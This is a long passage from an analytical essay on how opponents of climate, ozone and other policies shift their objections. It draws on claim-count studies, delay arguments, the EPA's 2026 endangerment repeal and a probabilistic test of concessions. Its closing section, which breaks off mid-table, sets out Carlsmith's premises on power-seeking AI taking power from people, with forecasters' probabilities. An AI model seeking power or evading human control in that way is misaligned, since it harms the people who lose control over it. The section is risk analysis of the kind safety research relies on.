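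The largest jump came in the second quarter of 2009, when the claim that climate policies are harmful made up more than 40 percent of the think tanks' claims. That June, the House of Representatives narrowly passed the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped emissions and let companies trade permits. Think tanks typically raised the claim when a bill was announced and again before a vote, and no change in climate science that quarter explains the jump. Feasibility objections can therefore become more common even when the people making them haven't just lost an argument over the science.

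Another policy claim, that clean energy won't work, changed less in response to bills. Its share rose steadily and was highest in the second quarter of 2020, although the cost of renewable energy had plummeted. An objection can evidently become more common while the evidence for it weakens, which is a problem for the view that evidence moves opponents from one objection to the next.

The type of attack on science also changed. Until about 2005, the think tanks mostly questioned models and data. After that, they increasingly accused scientists, campaigners and politicians of alarmism, bias and corruption. These accusations peaked in late 2009 and early 2010, after someone stole and published climate scientists' emails (Climategate).

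### Was science denial fading?

An earlier study seems to contradict this. Boussalis and Coan (2016), in *Text-Mining the Signals of Climate Change Doubt*, collected 16,028 documents that 19 organizations had published between January 1998 and August 2013. They concluded that the era of science denial was not over and that discussion of climate science had generally increased. Both also worked on the 2021 study, and the findings differ mostly because the two studies counted different things.

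In 2016 Boussalis and Coan counted topics. Their software had no taxonomy to follow and grouped words that tend to appear in the same documents. The researchers read examples from each group, named the topic, and marked it as science or policy. But a topic doesn't show what a document claims. A document that often uses words such as "medieval" and "millennial" is probably about the long-term climate record, and Boussalis and Coan assumed that it was arguing for natural causes. They thought this plausible from their own reading but didn't test it.

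Their science group also included topics they named alarmism, scientific misconduct and the integrity of the IPCC. In the 2021 taxonomy, these would fall under attacks on science and scientists, which remained common. Think tanks could therefore talk more about "science" while making fewer claims that warming wasn't happening, which resolves much of the contradiction.

Changes in the total volume of discussion account for some of the rest. Boussalis and Coan found that the totals for both science and policy climbed until around the end of 2009 and then declined. When the total is growing, an objection can become more frequent and still make up a smaller share of it.

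The Center for the Study of Carbon Dioxide and Global Change (CO2Science) was largely responsible for the growing emphasis on science after Climategate. It produced 4,592 of the documents, 29 percent of the total, and most of these were reviews of scientific papers. When Boussalis and Coan excluded it, science and policy received much more similar emphasis, although the emphasis on science still appeared to be rising after 2012.

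### "Old" and "new" denial on YouTube

The most quoted figures come from a campaign group. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *The New Climate Denial* (2024) applied the 2021 classifier to transcripts of 12,058 climate videos from 96 YouTube channels, posted between January 2018 and September 2023. People checked the classifier's results, according to The Japan Times (2024). The group reported that "new denial" had risen from 35 to 70 percent of all denial claims. The table gives the underlying shares, which add up to slightly more than 100 percent because of rounding.

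| Claim | Share in 2018 | Share in 2023 | The group's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is not happening | 48% | 14% | Old denial |
| Humans are not causing it | 17% | 16% | Old denial |
| Its impacts are beneficial or harmless | 4% | 6% | New denial |
| Climate solutions won't work | 9% | 30% | New denial |
| Climate science and the climate movement are unreliable | 23% | 35% | New denial |

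The size of the shift depends on how attacks on climate science and the climate movement are classified. The group counted them as new denial. But someone who calls climate science unreliable is often disputing that the warming is real or human-made, so it would be just as reasonable to count these attacks as old denial. Old denial would then have fallen from about 88 to about 65 percent and would still be the majority. The real change is that claims about solutions more than tripled their share, while the claim that warming isn't happening fell sharply.

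These claims are not new either, except perhaps on YouTube. Think tanks attacked climate policy in 62 percent of their documents in the 1990s. "Denial" is also a stronger word than Coan and his colleagues used. They recorded claims without judging whether they were true, and they acknowledged that mainstream experts also make a few of the claims in their taxonomy, such as that carbon capture is unproven.

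The group reported only shares. Old denial fell from 65 percent of claims in 2018 to 30 percent in 2023, so if the channels' total number of claims grew about 2.2 times, they made as many old denial claims in 2023 as in 2018.

YouTube's advertising rules may also have affected what its channels said. The company told reporters that it doesn't run ads on videos that contradict the scientific consensus on the "existence and causes" of climate change, according to the news story *Online wave of climate change denial tries to undermine green solutions*. Egypt Independent reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate wanted Google, which owns YouTube, to widen the ban, and that the center's analysis suggested the new arguments might help creators get around it. The ban could explain why claims that warming isn't happening fell so much, but not why claims about causes, which it also covers,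 hardly fell.

YouTube and the think tanks differ mostly because the speakers differ, so no single figure describes what contrarians as a whole were arguing in a given year. By 2018, attacks on solutions had been the think tanks' most common type of claim for a decade, while nearly half the claims on the YouTube channels were still that warming wasn't happening. *New paper about detecting climate misinformation on Twitter/X* (Cook, 2024) describes a study of five million tweets from the second half of 2022, in which personal attacks made up 40 percent of the contrarian tweets and conspiracy theories 20 percent.

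### Counts from 2025 and 2026

The most useful recent study, *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech* (Coan, Malla and colleagues, February 2026), counts claims in three decades of U.S. congressional floor speeches, beginning in 1994. The researchers revised the taxonomy to handle policy arguments better and to include the delay arguments that another team had listed. They also used a newer language model that can assign several claims to one paragraph, which the 2021 program couldn't do.

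The claim that climate solutions raise costs made up about a third of contrarian claims. Contrarian claims overall rose around the Kyoto negotiations of 1997, the Waxman-Markey debate of 2008 and 2009, and the Paris Agreement of 2015. Speeches were about five times as likely to challenge solutions after President Biden took office in 2021 as in the mid-2000s. But the researchers found no "sharp decline in denial rhetoric". Members of Congress had added arguments for delay to the older objections. In 2009, claims that warming wasn't happening or wasn't caused by humans jumped along with attacks on the Waxman-Markey bill.

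Other studies of Congress give different impressions. University of Colorado Boulder (2026) described an analysis of more than 13,000 climate messages that members posted on X in 2021. Meaghan Daly, a climate communication scholar at the university, said that conservative members' messages stressed costs, questioned feasibility or pointed to other countries, rather than denying the problem. *A Natural Language Processing Approach to Identifying Partisan Framing of Climate Change* instead found that Republicans increasingly used denialist language in speeches between 1987 and 2017, particularly around the term "global warming". Its method measures which words surround a term, so some of the increase could reflect a change in who still said "global warming" after others switched to "climate change", though that is a guess.

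In Britain, editorials opposing climate action outnumbered those supporting it in 2025 for the first time since the count began in 2011. Carbon Brief's *UK newspaper editorial opposition to climate action overtakes support for first time* (2026) counted nearly 100 opposing editorials. There were 44 the year before, according to Press Gazette's *Climate change scepticism almost extinct from UK national press*. Brooker's *Record opposition to climate action in UK national newspapers in 2025* (2026) found that the newspapers criticized climate policies but didn't deny that the climate was changing. In the first half of 2026, they published 63 editorials calling for more oil and gas drilling in the North Sea, more than twice as many as in all of 2025 (Carbon Brief, *UK newspapers have already printed 63 editorials in 2026*, 2026).

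### What the counts do to the sequence claim

The counts support part of the claim that objections follow a sequence. Among the think tanks after 2008, on YouTube after 2018 and in Congress over three decades, the emphasis moved toward attacking solutions, which concedes more than any other objection the researchers counted.

The steps in between are missing, however. On YouTube, the share of claims that warming isn't happening fell 34 percentage points in five years, but the share of claims about causes also fell one point, and the share of claims that warming is harmless rose only two. Attacks on solutions and on scientists accounted for nearly all the remaining gains. The severity objection was also a minor theme in the 1990s, appearing in 13 percent of the think tanks' documents.

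Feasibility objections were also already among the most common in the think tanks' earliest documents, so they can't have been a last resort. In Congress, the newer arguments were mostly added to the older ones. This is closer to the repertoire view, though that view has to allow for the emphasis shifting in one direction for a decade or more.

### Totals and individual speakers

Totals like these can shift even if the speakers and their positions stay the same. Suppose one think tank makes 100 claims a year, 80 about science and 20 about policy, and another makes 100 with the proportions reversed. Science then accounts for half of all claims. If the second think tank triples its output and both keep the same proportions, science falls to 35 percent of the total (140 claims out of 400).

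Real organizations do specialize in this way. Coan and colleagues compared claims with funding for 14 of the think tanks. Those that got more of their money from ten major conservative donors devoted more of their claims to denying the problem and attacking scientists, and fewer to solutions. The sample is small, but if the pattern is real, a change in who received money could shift the totals by itself. A single writer can also affect the totals. Thomas Gale Moore of the Hoover Institution wrote almost all of the 1990s documents claiming that warming would improve people's health.

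A single organization can show a different trend from the total. Boussalis and Coan tracked the Heartland Institute, one of the most active think tanks on climate, and found that from 2002 it moved steadily from arguments about policy toward arguments about science, including attacks on scientists. This is the opposite of the shift expected under the sequence claim. In the same year, the Republican strategist Frank Luntz advised his party in a memo that there was "still a window of opportunity to challenge the science". Boussalis and Coan noted the coincidence but had no evidence that Heartland was acting on his advice.

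The Center for American Progress, a think tank allied with the Democrats (Davidson, 2025, *Report tries to identify Congress' climate science skeptics*), keeps a list of members of Congress who publicly deny the scientific consensus on human-caused climate change. In December 2025 it listed 119 members, all Republicans, down from 123 in the previous Congress. According to the center's *Climate Deniers of the 119th Congress and the Second Trump Administration*, 11 of the 123 had lost or not run again, two had joined the cabinet and JD Vance had become vice president, while 13 of the new members were deniers. These changes alone would give 122. The other three may have changed their position or left Congress in some other way. Almost all the change that the list can account for came from members leaving and arriving.

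## Climate change: arguments for delay and returns to denial

*Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) examines the reasoning behind attacks on climate solutions, which counts of those attacks don't capture. It lists 12 arguments for delay, all of which accept that climate change is real.

The ten researchers started from arguments they knew through their own work. They then refined the list using testimony submitted to the Massachusetts legislature between 2013 and 2018 and news coverage from Germany, Britain, Norway and the United States. They sorted the arguments into four groups by what the speaker denies: that it is our responsibility to act, that transformative changes are necessary, that cutting emissions is desirable given the costs, or that cutting them is still possible.

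| Group | Argument | What the speaker claims |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect responsibility | Individualism | Consumers should cut their own emissions |
| | Whataboutism | Others emit more, so they should act first |
| | The "free rider" excuse | If we cut emissions, others will take advantage |
| Push weak solutions | Technological optimism | New technology will soon bring emissions down |
| | Fossil fuel solutionism | The fossil fuel industry is part of the solution |
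| | All talk, little action | Our targets and our record already make us leaders |
| | No sticks, just carrots | Only voluntary measures are acceptable |
| Stress the downsides | Appeal to social justice | Climate policy costs jobs and burdens ordinary people |
| | Appeal to well-being | Giving up fossil fuels threatens basic living standards |
| | Policy perfectionism | We must go slowly or lose public support |
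| Surrender | Change is impossible | Societies can't change that much |
| | Doomism | It is already too late |

Arguments about downsides and arguments for surrender are feasibility objections. Arguments for weak solutions are mostly closer to urgency objections, because the speaker offers a weak measure as a reason to delay stronger ones. Redirecting responsibility doesn't fit the five objections well, because someone can accept that the harm is real, serious, curable and urgent and still want another country to deal with it.

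### The grain of truth in each group

The British politician Nigel Farage complained that his country produced only 1.8 percent of the world's carbon dioxide, so he did not "get" closing its aluminum smelters and most of its steel production. He was right that Britain can't stop climate change alone, and if a smelter's customers buy from abroad instead, the emissions continue there. But fifty countries with Britain's share would produce 90 percent of the world's emissions, and each could make the same complaint. Industries also use this argument against each other. A board member of a car manufacturer said a carbon price wouldn't work unless agriculture paid it too, while the Irish Farmers Association suggested that everyone could start by driving cleaner cars.

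Matt Hancock, then Britain's health secretary, gave an example of technological optimism when he said, "I am told that electric planes are on the horizon." New technology does cut emissions, and renewable energy has become far cheaper. But electric planes can't cut emissions until they are in service, and Lamb and colleagues point out that such promises tend not to be met on time and are then replaced by new ones. Waiting can also hold a technology back, as it did with DuPont's substitutes for CFCs.

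David O'Donnell of the Massachusetts Petroleum Council warned that if fossil fuel use ended "tomorrow", tractors would run dry and people would starve. That is true, but an orderly transition would take decades. His warning depends on the assumption that nothing would replace the product, as did DuPont's $8 billion estimate for CFCs. Other arguments about downsides are harder to dismiss, since a badly designed fuel tax can hurt poor households.

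The example of surrender comes from a New Yorker opinion article, which said of the climate apocalypse that "we need to admit that we can't prevent it". Some damage can no longer be prevented, but harm grows with each further rise in temperature, so missing one target doesn't make the next one pointless. Unlike Farage's argument, the argument for surrender requires taking the danger very seriously.

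Lamb and colleagues acknowledged that people may use these arguments in good faith. They didn't try to judge motives, and they didn't measure how often people use the arguments or how much effect they have. In their view, a legitimate concern becomes a delay argument when the speaker misrepresents the issue or treats action as impossible, so the wording alone isn't enough to tell whether a statement belongs on the list. They also noted that people often repeat these arguments alongside outright denial, which fits the repertoire view better than the sequence claim.

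### Delay by advocates of action

Advocates of climate action can cause delay too. A researcher who had worked with three of the ten made this point in a published reply, with two of the examples coming from the ten's own paper. One was the demand for transformative change, which may crowd out smaller measures available now if campaigners accept nothing less. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, so an early cut is worth more than the same cut later. Small steps can also lead to large changes, as rooftop solar panels have begun to do in power systems.

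The other example was the paper's criticism of target setting. Targets alone are plainly not enough, but investors and social movements can hold governments to them, and an international agreement may have to start with them. The reply added that a focus on adapting to climate change can also delay emissions cuts by making the risks seem smaller than they are.

The first point is a problem for the whole second group. Calling a solution weak assumes an answer to how much change is necessary, and people who want strong climate policy disagree about that. Under this scheme, an economist who sincerely thinks a modest carbon price is enough would count as a delayer.

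### What 1,580 Americans believed

In *Beyond denial*, Rhodes and Kulin (2026) tested whether people who believe the 12 arguments want less climate policy. They wrote 48 statements based on the arguments and put them to a representative sample of 1,580 Americans in an online survey in May 2024. They described the results for general readers in an April 2026 DeSmog article, *Despite Trump Actions, the Most Dangerous Climate Argument Today Isn’t Denial*.

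Beliefs matching most of the arguments were widespread. Whataboutism had the strongest link to low support for climate policy, though only about a third of respondents agreed with it. People who wanted only voluntary measures, or who saw climate policy mainly as a threat to social justice, were also less supportive.

Most respondents expected innovation to play a central role in solving climate change, and they were more likely than others to favor climate policies. People who thought the solution depends on individuals cutting their own footprints were also more likely to favor them. Rhodes and Kulin suggested that those who expected innovation to play a central role may see public investment as the way to get the technology.

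Another possible explanation is that people who doubt that climate change is a problem have no reason to agree that technology will solve it. Those who agree would then tend to be people who accept the problem and would favor climate policy anyway. Either way, technological optimism may work as an excuse for a minister who mentions electric planes when asked about a flight tax, without making voters who expect better batteries any less willing to act.

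In the DeSmog article, the two wrote that presenting climate policy as a threat to social justice "significantly reduced" support for government action. A single survey can't establish that, because someone who already dislikes fuel taxes may bring up fairness, or China, as a respectable reason to oppose them.

### Sweden: from market solutions to organized denial

In part of the Swedish debate, delay came before denial, the reverse of the sequence claim. *A Road to Denial* (Ekberg and Pressfeldt, 2022) follows three men through 26 publications, mostly from the business-funded think tank Timbro, and 146 newspaper articles from 1988 to 2000. All three later joined the movement against climate policy.

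Sweden had no major fossil fuel extraction industry, and its heavy industry had a reason to take climate change seriously in the late 1980s because the country was planning to close its nuclear power plants. Business leaders cited the threat of warming as a reason to keep them open.

Lars Bern, a businessman who had run a methanol fuel project, was the lead author of an environmental manifesto that Timbro published in 1990. He and his co-authors accepted that emissions were a problem. They argued that emissions came from too many small sources for any government to plan around, so consumers and markets, including emissions trading, should reduce them instead. Bern later chaired The Natural Step, a consultancy that helped companies become greener.

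In the mid-1990s, the physicist Tor Ragnar Gerholm accused The Natural Step of promoting "natural science fundamentalism". Bern left the organization in early 1997. Less than fifteen years after Gerholm's attack, Bern, who had earlier designed climate policy, repeated his old opponent's accusation in his book *Chill-Out*, writing that "green fundamentalism" was driving climate alarms.

Bern is the clearest case of someone moving in the opposite direction to the one the sequence claim predicts. The other two had opposed climate policy for longer. In 1994 the resource economist Marian Radetzki published a column titled "Don't do anything about emissions", which argued that no measures to stabilize the climate were economically defensible even over 300 years. Gerholm was disputing the IPCC's conclusions by 1995 and belonged to a project run by S. Fred Singer, who also campaigned against the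 ozone treaty. In 1998 Gerholm wrote that "we can definitely wait" before taking costly measures, because nobody could know what the climate would do in a hundred years. This is a plain urgency objection, and he made it after disputing the science.

Ekberg and Pressfeldt attribute the three men's path to their shared belief that markets handle complex problems better than governments. In 1990 this belief led them to support climate action through emissions trading, and later to resist direct regulation. By then they had won much of what they wanted. The European Union adopted emissions trading in 2003, and Sweden moved to stop setting separate carbon dioxide limits for plants covered by the trading system. Organized opposition grew after that, between 2006 and 2015, so it can't have been a response to losing the argument.

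Ekberg and Pressfeldt picked the three partly because they ended up in the movement, so their study can't show how many other advocates of market solutions in 1990 kept their views.

Vowles, Ekberg and Hultman (2024), in *Climate Obstruction in Sweden*, report that a different group, the far right, has recently returned to rejecting climate science outright and has pushed the conservative-liberal government toward its policies. They also classify Sweden's long consensus on combining growth with environmental protection as obstruction, because the resulting emissions cuts fall short of the Paris Agreement. The reply to Lamb and colleagues applies here too, since those gradual cuts were still larger than those of some other industrialized countries.

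### The endangerment finding, 2003 to 2026

The US government itself returned to disputing climate science. In 2009 the EPA had found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to limit pollutants from new vehicles once it makes such a finding, and every later limit on greenhouse gases from cars and trucks was based on the 2009 finding.

The Energy Department published a report disputing the danger on July 29, 2025. Its five authors included John Christy, whose satellite record had once seemed to show no warming. That month, the EPA proposed repealing the 2009 finding. The agency had relied on an earlier draft of the report, as a coalition of states and local governments pointed out in its comments. According to E&E News' *DOE climate report could create problems for EPA*, the proposal used science only as an "alternative" rationale, and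 nearly all of that science came from the report. The main argument was that the Clean Air Act gave the EPA no authority over greenhouse gases as a cause of climate change.

The Energy Department disbanded the group that wrote the report, and a federal judge ordered the department to release the group's records. E&E News' *Why EPA might purge climate skepticism from its endangerment repeal* reports that former EPA officials and lawyers said the agency would probably drop the report. They said the EPA couldn't substitute other scientific claims without issuing a new proposal, which would take time.

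The EPA announced the final repeal on February 12, 2026. A footnote in its *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) states that the agency is not relying on the report "for any aspect of this final action". The law firm Jackson Walker, in *EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding, Repeals All Vehicle GHG Standards*, described this as a strategy of arguing about legal authority rather than climate science.

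*Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026), an analysis from Harvard's environmental law program, traced most of the arguments to 2003, when the EPA under President George W. Bush refused to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles.

| Argument | Closest kind of objection | 2003 refusal | July 2025 proposal | February 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Clean Air Act covers only local and regional pollution | None (legal) | Made | Main ground | Main ground |
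| Congress has not clearly authorized so large a policy | None (legal) | Made in an earlier form | Made | Separate ground |
| Limits on vehicles would achieve too little | Feasibility | Made | Supporting point | Separate ground |
| The science is unsettled or the danger overstated | Urgency in 2003, severity in 2025 | Made | Alternative ground | Dropped as a ground |

Between July 2025 and February 2026 the EPA moved from disputing the danger toward arguing that its rules were futile, which is the direction the sequence claim predicts. But the agency had already made the futility argument in 2003, and its administrator "continues to harbor concerns" about the science, according to the rule. The EPA dropped the argument that was hardest to defend in court.

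The legal arguments are consistent with all five premises. The EPA concluded that Congress should decide how the country responds to climate change. This redirects responsibility, but it may also be correct law. The main obstacle is *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the 2007 case in which the Supreme Court rejected the agency's 2003 refusal. The justices held that the Clean Air Act's definition of "air pollutant" covers greenhouse gases and that the EPA had to make a scientific judgment about whether they contribute to climate change. The EPA now reads that decision as settling only the general definition, and it says that later rulings require a narrower reading of the section on vehicles. If the courts disagree, the agency will have given up scientific arguments, the only kind that the 2007 decision clearly allows.

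### A remedy too small to count

The futility argument depends on an EPA estimate that ending greenhouse gas emissions from all American vehicles would make the world 0.037°C cooler in 2100 than it would otherwise be. The agency halved that figure to 0.019°C to approximate the effect of the latest standards. It called both amounts trivial and noted that measured global temperature had varied by 0.14°C between 2016 and 2025.

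The comparison with measured temperature shows only that the effect would be hard to detect. A lasting difference remains after year-to-year ups and downs average out. The chemical industry made a similar mistake about ozone when it treated a loss too small to measure as a reason to wait.

The EPA's estimate also supports whataboutism on a large scale. In 2009 the agency estimated that American vehicles produced 4.3 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, more than twice the share of carbon dioxide that Farage gave for all of Britain. If that is too little to regulate, hardly any source is large enough, because anyone can divide emissions into shares that small. The D.C. Circuit dealt with the same problem in its 1976 leaded gasoline case by letting the EPA add up lead from several sources.

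Standards that prevent only a small share of warming can still be worth their cost. The EPA estimates that the latest standards would prevent 1 percent or less of the projected warming, and that repealing them would save more than $1.3 trillion. Assuming harm rises in proportion to warming, preventing 1 percent of the warming would be worth $1.3 trillion if the total harm were $130 trillion. Economists disagree about the total, and about whether Americans should count harm to other countries. The EPA said that none of its grounds for the repeal relied on its formal cost-benefit analysis, so it called the benefit negligible without setting a value on the harm avoided.

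The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *The Trump EPA's Endangerment Finding Repeal*, argued that the agency was still challenging climate science but presenting its objections as statutory ones. Parts of the rule support this. The EPA objected on attribution, calling the causal links between emissions and harm "too uncertain, conjectural, remote", and on severity, writing that rising greenhouse gas levels had not done as much damage in the United States as the 2009 finding anticipated. Yet the agency assumed that standard climate models were valid for its futility calculation, so it was arguing in the alternative, as the tobacco companies did.

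### The dispute in court

Opponents filed the first lawsuit on February 18, 2026, the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register. The case went to the D.C. Circuit, and dozens of other challengers joined it. In April, sixteen environmental and health groups asked the EPA to reconsider the rule (Earthjustice, *Petition for Reconsideration of EPA's Final Rule*, 2026). In June, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (Chemnick, 2026) reported another suit over the agency's procedure.

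On July 29 about 20 states, several large cities and environmental groups asked the court to pause the case for 30 days. They objected that the EPA had replaced the futility analysis in its proposal, which used the Energy Department's draft, with one based on "previously undisclosed methodologies, data, assumptions, and inputs" (quoted in Menton 2026, *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*). Menton, who supports the repeal, called their reason "beyond trivial". He suspects the challengers of stalling in the hope that a Democratic president will take office in 2029 and reverse the policy.

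His suspicion is reasonable, but delay also hurts the challengers, because the repeal took effect on April 20 and the vehicle limits are gone while the case is pending. By mid-August the court had not set a schedule for arguments on the merits, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that opposes climate regulation.

Meanwhile, however, the Justice Department was arguing before the Supreme Court that the Clean Air Act makes the EPA, not states or cities, the country's primary regulator of greenhouse gases. The case concerned whether state courts can hold oil companies liable for climate damage. Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback*, suggested that the conflict might explain why the EPA's repeal of carbon limits for power plants had been under White House review since May. The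 Justice Department acknowledged the repeal of the endangerment finding in a footnote to its brief.

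## Why objections shift, and how to tell honest doubt from tactical retreat

In all four disputes, opponents of action changed which objections they stressed, and new evidence was only one of the reasons. Evidence mattered most in March 1988, when DuPont's managers learned that ozone had fallen across the northern hemisphere and agreed within a week to stop making CFCs. Pending regulation better explains why American think tanks turned their criticism to climate policy in the second quarter of 2009, as a bill approached a vote in the House.

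Lawsuits can prolong an objection or end it. The tobacco companies disputed the cause of lung cancer partly because they feared lawsuits from sick smokers, and they stopped once lawyers had their internal files. A company's commercial position can also change, as it did for General Motors when it adopted catalytic converters. Sometimes the objection stays the same and different people make it, as happened in the ozone dispute after DuPont reversed its position.

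A bill, a lawsuit or a new product changes how useful an objection is to the person making it, but only evidence bears on whether the objection is true. The timing of a shift is therefore a clue to its cause, but a weak one, because several causes often arrive together. Between 1986 and 1988, for example, DuPont faced alarming ozone measurements, a new treaty and the prospect of a market for substitutes.

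### Doubting the problem because of the cure

People with nothing to sell can also have a reason to prefer one belief over another. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) of Duke University's business school tested whether people are more likely to doubt a problem when they dislike the proposed remedy. Three of their four studies were experiments on climate change, air pollution that harms the lungs, and crime, with 120 to 188 participants each, according to Duke Today (2014).

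In the climate experiment, some participants read about a remedy that involved taxes or government regulation, and others read about new technologies promoted through the free market. Everyone then judged whether the world would warm as much as scientists expected, and the scientists' estimate was the same for both groups. IFLScience reported that 22 percent of the Republicans who had read about regulation said it would, compared with 55 percent of those who had read about the free market.

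The effect is not limited to conservatives. In the crime study, people who supported gun control also became more skeptical of a problem when they disliked its solution. *Solution Aversion* may have needed that fourth study to show this because researchers mostly pick topics that conservatives have a motive to reject. *Science Denial Across the Political Divide* makes this point about topic choice and predicts more denial among liberals on topics such as the safety of genetically modified food.

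The 33-point gap is probably an overestimate. If 30 Republicans read each version, which is plausible for samples of this size, the true gap could be anywhere from about 10 to 56 points. The closest thing to a replication is a much larger study, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026). It first repeated earlier experiments on three well-known messages with 3,216 people and found limited evidence that the messages persuaded anyone. It then tested the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes.

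The messages also worked about equally well on both parties, which is evidence against theories that a message tailored to one side's values will move that side most. Campbell and Kay were both on Voelkel's team. The two studies measured different things, so the larger one doesn't refute the smaller, but it is good reason to expect changing the proposed remedy to shift opinion by a few points rather than thirty.

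Even a small effect of this kind complicates the sequence claim. Someone who says that warming isn't happening may be objecting mainly to a carbon tax. If the evidence later forces her to drop that claim and she criticizes the tax instead, she looks as if she is retreating, though the tax was her main objection all along. Lars Bern in Sweden may be an example, since he accepted the climate problem while the proposed remedy was emissions trading.

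Some of this behavior is reasonable. *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science*, a 2014 column in the Bangor Daily News, compared it to that of a patient who would take a pill without question but asks for a second opinion when his doctor prescribes a year of grueling treatment. He is right to ask, because under the rule of acting when *p* × *H* × *r* exceeds *C*, a harsher treatment requires a higher *p*, and so better evidence. But its harshness is no evidence about whether he is ill. Campbell and Kay's participants judged only how much the world would warm, so the remedy should have made no difference to their answers unless it gave them reason to trust or distrust the person describing it.

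The same ambiguity affects the claim that nothing can be done. In *Climate Change Risk Communication* (2009), the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman pointed out that this belief can cause inaction or excuse it. People who think they can't help will sensibly put their effort elsewhere, but people who are bored by the subject may also say they can't help, because it is more polite. Sandman thought the two were often hard to tell apart, but his account suggests a test. If someone learns of a remedy that works and still won't act, a sense of futility probably wasn't the reason.

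### Arguments that contradict each other

Lewandowsky, Cook and Lloyd (2016), in *The 'Alice in Wonderland' mechanics of the rejection of (climate) science*, looked for a different sign of a fixed conclusion. They reported more than 100 pairs of arguments against climate science that can't both be true. For example, some contrarians say that the temperature record is too unreliable to show warming, and also that warming stopped in 1998, which only a reliable record could show.

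Another pair of objections concerns climate sensitivity, the amount of warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. Contrarians favor low values, around 1.5°C, but also argue that the climate has always changed naturally. These claims conflict, because the slight variations in sunlight that caused past changes could have produced large swings only if the climate is very sensitive. If it is, carbon dioxide will also warm it a great deal.

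Contradictory objections may come from different people, since members of a movement can disagree, as Rahmstorf's quarreling skeptics did. Lewandowsky and his colleagues therefore looked for individuals who had contradicted themselves. Ian Plimer, an Australian critic of climate science, wrote in one book both that carbon dioxide keeps the planet warm and that temperature and carbon dioxide "are not connected". Lewandowsky and his colleagues also argued that scientists who disagree try to settle the matter, whereas contrarians seldom argue with one another.

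Their explanation is that the arguments agree at a higher level, since each one implies that something is wrong with the science and that governments needn't cut emissions. On this view, a contradiction doesn't matter to the speaker as long as the conclusion stands.

The list overstates the problem, however. It pairs "my country should not cut emissions" with "global warming is natural", but both could be true. It also pairs the British campaigner Christopher Monckton's statement that temperatures had hardly changed for nearly a decade with his complaint that officials had altered the data to exaggerate warming. Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that warming might well have stopped if the data exaggerated it. A critic can also use a record he distrusts to show that his opponents' own evidence doesn't support them. Some pairs may be arguments in the alternative, like those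 lawyers make.

Plimer's two statements are harder to excuse, because he stated both as fact. But the quotations show only that such cases exist. Lewandowsky and his colleagues didn't measure how often contrarians contradict themselves, or whether they do so more often than other people who write long books about politics.

### What a concession should change

Someone who doubted two of the five premises from the start can honestly move from one objection to the other, but her overall confidence in the case for action should rise.

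Suppose a skeptic gives each of the five premises in the case for action a probability of 0.8, assuming the premises before it are true. The chance that all five are true is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 0.33. If new evidence then establishes the first premise beyond doubt, her total should rise to 0.41. She can still oppose action, since 0.41 may be too low to justify an expensive remedy. But if her total is still 0.33, her confidence in the other four premises must have fallen, to about 0.76 each if it fell equally.

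Learning that the first premise is true can't by itself explain that fall, because she had already assumed it when she estimated the others. If she has no other reason, she probably started from the conclusion and adjusted her doubts to fit. The table continues the example as evidence establishes more premises.

| Premises established | Total if she keeps the others at 0.8 | Confidence in each remaining premise that would keep the total at 0.33 |
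|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| One | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Two | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Three | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Four | 0.80 | 0.33 |

After one concession, the unexplained fall is only four points on each premise, and nobody knows their own confidence that precisely. After four, she has to think the last premise is probably false, though she once thought it very likely true. So we learn little about a person from a single change of objection, but much more from a series of changes that leaves their overall confidence the same. Even then, the person may not be lying. Campbell and Kay's participants presumably believed their answers. Showing bad faith takes other evidence, such as the tobacco companies' private documents, which contradicted their public statements.

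In practice, evidence for one premise often bears on the others. Suppose tests confirm that a chemical is getting into drinking water, but at a tenth of the feared concentration. She now accepts that the problem exists and has good reason to think it less serious. If she lowers her confidence that it is serious from 0.8 to 0.5 and leaves the other three premises alone, the total falls to 0.26. It is reasonable for her to concede a premise and still become less convinced overall.

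Evidence for one premise can also support another. The American blood surveys supported both the premise about cause and the premise about a remedy, because blood lead fell along with the lead in gasoline. Someone who had started at 0.8 on every premise should have moved to about 0.51 on the whole argument. A lead company that conceded the premise about cause should also have conceded much of the premise about a remedy.

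People also hold on to their position because they distrust the messenger. In a 2016 experiment by two of the three researchers, Cook and Lewandowsky, some participants learned that 97 percent of climate scientists agree on the basics. Strong supporters of free markets became less inclined to accept human-caused warming, because they trusted the scientists less. The researchers showed that a consistent reasoner could do the same, since near-unanimity looks like more evidence of collusion to someone who already suspects that scientists collude.

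That reasoner can explain the fall, but her explanation can be checked. If the scientists she distrusts turn out to have been right about a premise she doubted, she should trust them more about the remaining premises, because otherwise no evidence they produced could ever count.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Arguments about the risk of AI allow the same test, because one influential version has explicit premises and numbers. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) assesses the danger that AI systems will take power from people by 2070. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability of each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same questions to superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, and Carlsmith published the comparison in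 *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power, makes plans, and understands what power would do for those plans | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 90% |
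| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% |
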